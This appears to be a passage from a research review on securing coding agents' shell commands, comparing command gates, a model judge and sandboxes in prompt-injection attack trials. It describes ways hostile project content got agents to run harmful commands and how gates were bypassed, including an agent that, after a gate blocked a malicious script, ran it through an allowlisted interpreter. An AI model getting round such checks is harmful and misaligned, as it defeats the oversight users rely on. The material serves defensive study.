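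In 26 of the 92 attack trials, the agent's settings already permitted the attack's effect. The settings restricted it in the other 66, but the attack still took effect in 56 of them. The second model accounted for 12 of the 13 failed attacks. In nine of those 12, it never issued a shell command. In two, it added a wrapper to the command, which triggered the gate's approval prompt. A gate blocked the intended command in only one.

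These trials show that the flaws can be exploited in real products. They don't show how often an agent would trigger one in normal use, because the prompts were direct requests to run the test command.

### Reading the command once

ShellPlan, Li's repaired gate, starts the programs itself, so the command line isn't read a second time. It translates the line into a plan that lists each program, its arguments and where its output goes, and refers any line with unsupported shell features for approval. MathTran similarly protected itself from hostile formulas by supporting only a safe part of a language.

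ShellPlan then checks each permitted program's arguments against a specification, which lists the acceptable options and the number of files the program may take. An early version without these specifications allowed 32 of the 55 cases built from permitted programs.

If the plan passes the first check, ShellPlan expands the variables and wildcards itself and then checks the arguments again, because expansion can change them.

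ShellPlan also checks things that a command line doesn't show. A permitted program must be stored outside the workspace, so that a project can't supply its own program under a trusted name. Oberdiek pointed out this danger for TeX in 2009. Before running git, ShellPlan inspects the project's git settings, which can name other programs for git to start. If the user has allowed writes, it checks the destination again as it opens the file, in case another process has replaced a folder with a link since the first check.

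ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases, and none of 207 further attacks from exercises in which several models tried to defeat it. However, Li both built and tested ShellPlan, and the tested version had already been repaired. Two rounds of line-by-line review had found 14 security faults in earlier versions. A third round found one more, in which a specially prepared folder got past the protection for git's files. Gaps in larger products are less surprising when a careful author needed several attempts to secure a small gate.

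ShellPlan referred fairly few harmless commands for approval, 12 of 161 read-only ones, and it allowed none of 316 commands that did more than read. Two of the agents' own gates each allowed two of the 316, and they stopped more of the harmless commands, 28 and 37.

Results on recorded sessions from real projects were more mixed. In one collection, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In another, it admitted none of 108, because every command began by moving to the project folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. About 90% of the refusals across both collections came from that step and one missing text utility, so most of them look fixable.

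Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a related design that checks a description of an action instead of shell text. The description gives the operation, the files it will touch and the identity of the program. The agent can supply this description directly, or a translator can produce it from a command line and refer anything it can't interpret. Like Li, Jing compared the decisions with what changed on disk. Without the gate, 25 of 65 test commands had effects they shouldn't have. With the gate, none did, and no harmless command was blocked.

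The design has limits that better parsing would not remove. Jing's gate can't carry information from one statement to the next, and it can't see effects outside the file system. Its rules also need changes when moved to another operating system. Of 82 rules and cases that Jing reviewed while moving the gate from Windows to Linux, 43 could be expressed in a different form and 21 behaved differently. One rule had the opposite meaning after a faithful translation. ShellPlan's specifications probably depend on the operating system too, since Li checked them against particular versions of the Linux tools.

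### A strict gate compared with a model judge

Li's ten-model experiment also tested a language model as the judge. The table separates the six standard development tasks from the four designed to call for shell features that ShellPlan does not support.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Unsupported-feature tasks completed (of 40) | Typical checking time per task |
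|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 53 | 40 | none |
| One agent's existing gate | 56 | 45 | 39 | 2 ms |
| Model judge | 6 | 50 | 37 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 1 ms |

Agents completed 87 of the 100 harmless tasks with the model judge and 74 with ShellPlan. They completed 19 fewer tasks with ShellPlan than with no gate, and 15 of those 19 required unsupported features. The remaining difference of four could be due to chance.

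The four smaller models accounted for most of the loss, while the six strongest still finished every standard task. Strong models can usually rewrite a refused command in a form the gate accepts, but weak ones often give up. A strict gate may therefore cause less loss as models improve.

The model judge did well given that it had no specifications. It missed some attacks and took thousands of times longer than ShellPlan, though six seconds per task may be acceptable for work that takes minutes. Its main advantage is that it can assess any command, including interpreters and test runners, which ShellPlan refers for approval. When a person is present, those referrals become prompts, which bring back approval fatigue.

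Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested a model judge in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They ran six agents on coding tasks whose files and services contained malicious instructions. When the agents approved everything automatically, 95.6% of the attackers' goals succeeded. When a separate model reviewed the permission requests, 29.2% succeeded, but the share of legitimate work completed also fell, from 95.4% to 77.1%. This judge missed more attacks and obstructed more legitimate work than Li's did, although the two studies used different models, tasks and attacks.

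### When the strict gate permits tests

ShellPlan's guarantee does not cover test runs, which caused all 44 policy breaches among the 398 steps it admitted when Li permitted a test runner. The ordinary gates did almost as well under the same rules, with three of them allowing 46 breaches in 390 admitted steps, 48 in 402 and 48 in 400. On everyday work, permitting tests therefore removed nearly all the advantage of ShellPlan's design. The breaches were probably harmless, because the sessions were normal development and tests often write temporary files. But the gate could not distinguish those test runs from one that ran code the model had just written to do damage.

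The benchmark by Zhu and colleagues includes an attack that shows the same problem. A gate blocked a malicious checking script that the project's documents described as necessary. The agent finished the real work and then ran the script anyway through an interpreter on its allowlist. In another run, the agent completed the same task without the script, so the script was unnecessary.

Zhu and colleagues tested each defence by switching it on and off while keeping the model and the other settings fixed.

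| Defence | Attack goals achieved, off → on | Legitimate work completed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Limits on network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |

Each defence had its own tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The denylist's excellent score does not contradict Chen and Lin's finding that denylists have many gaps, because the malicious instructions asked for particular operations that the lists presumably covered.

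The results behind these averages also varied widely between agents. With an allowlist, attackers still achieved 95% of their goals against one agent but only 18% against another. Limits on file paths stopped every attack on two agents and made almost no difference to two others. This category includes both operating-system sandboxes and checks inside an agent's own file tools, which might explain the difference.

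The network and read-only limits were the most consistent, but they also prevented the most work. Nearly all of the tasks they blocked needed the network or had to save a change. An operator can avoid much of this by allowing access to the one site or folder that a task requires, but an attacker could then use the same access.

### Approval must never loosen the sandbox

Since gates and sandboxes miss different things, using both should help. Whether it does depends on how an agent connects them. Let A be the harmful commands that the gate wrongly allows, and B the harmful commands that the sandbox fails to contain. If the sandbox stays on whatever the gate decides, only commands in both groups do harm:

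harm = A ∩ B

If approval switches the sandbox off, every harmful command that the gate allows does harm:

harm = A

In the 55 cases built from permitted programs, design A contained 39 commands and design B contained none, counting only lasting file changes. Under B, the agent's allow rules let all 39 commands run outside the sandbox, which would have prevented these changes if it had stayed on. Approving a command must therefore never loosen the sandbox. Li reached the same conclusion and designed ShellPlan never to alter the sandbox it runs in.

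The gate still blocks some changes to project files that the sandbox allows. With project writes allowed, the sandbox let through 20 of the 28 changes. The agent's read-only rules allowed only 15, so using both would let through at most 15.

A sandbox can safely justify fewer prompts, because its limits still apply to any command the gate wrongly allows. But approval doesn't justify a weaker sandbox, because both the gate and human approvers judge a command by its text, which may not show what the command will do.

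Some products deliberately loosen the sandbox for approved commands. *Run Modes*, a documentation page for the widely used coding agent Cursor, describes a recommended mode that runs allowlisted calls immediately and sandboxes other shell commands where it can. A model judge reviews the rest, and Cursor warns that the judge "can make mistakes". Cursor states on another page that allowlisted commands "skip sandbox restrictions and run immediately". Similarly, Claude Code can retry commands outside the sandbox, and an allow rule can approve those retries.

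A single allow rule lets a command run without prompting the user and also gives it access to the whole computer. The rule does both because some tools don't work in a sandbox, and a user who has approved one expects it to run. But these are different permissions, and the user should be asked for each separately.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes rules of this kind, based on building one agent and testing ten others. Leaving the sandbox should require approval each time, and a lasting permission should cover only commands that match exactly. An agent's most permissive mode should skip the approval prompts but keep the sandbox. In every tested agent with a mode that skipped prompts, that mode also removed the sandbox.

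Joshi also recommends parsing each command in two separate ways. The gate should approve a command only if it can account for every character exactly as the shell would, but refuse it if even a loose reading looks dangerous. Joshi's own agent did not yet meet this standard for approving commands.

Requiring an identical command adds little protection when the command runs tests, because the model can change the tests. Jing's gate is stricter and issues a single-use approval tied to the exact arguments, the files involved and a fingerprint of their content. That approval may still not cover everything a program loads after it starts.

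*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a better arrangement for programs that run other code. One policy controls both the gate's decision and the sandbox around every program the gate starts, and interpreters may run only while that sandbox is active. The gate then only has to confirm that a script will run inside the sandbox, which is much easier than predicting what the script will do.

Users of existing products can partly achieve this with settings. A Claude Code user can require a prompt for every retry outside the sandbox instead of turning these retries off, and Anthropic says this overrides any allow rule. If an organisation turns these retries off for its developers, Claude Code also ignores settings in a project's files that would weaken the sandbox.

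The drawback of following the rule is that a tool that can't run in the sandbox stops working until somebody grants it more access. If access to one more folder or site isn't enough, somebody should decide separately whether to make an exception.

There is little direct evidence yet on how well a strict gate and a sandbox work together. ShellPlan stopped all five attacks in a trial when Li connected it to a real agent, but the commands ran outside that agent's sandbox, under a separate account with few privileges. The trial also showed that the agent's start-up routine ran a program named in the project's settings before the model had done anything. Neither protection covered this, because the program ran outside the sandbox and no command reached the gate. Li prevented it by keeping the start-up routine away from the project's git settings.
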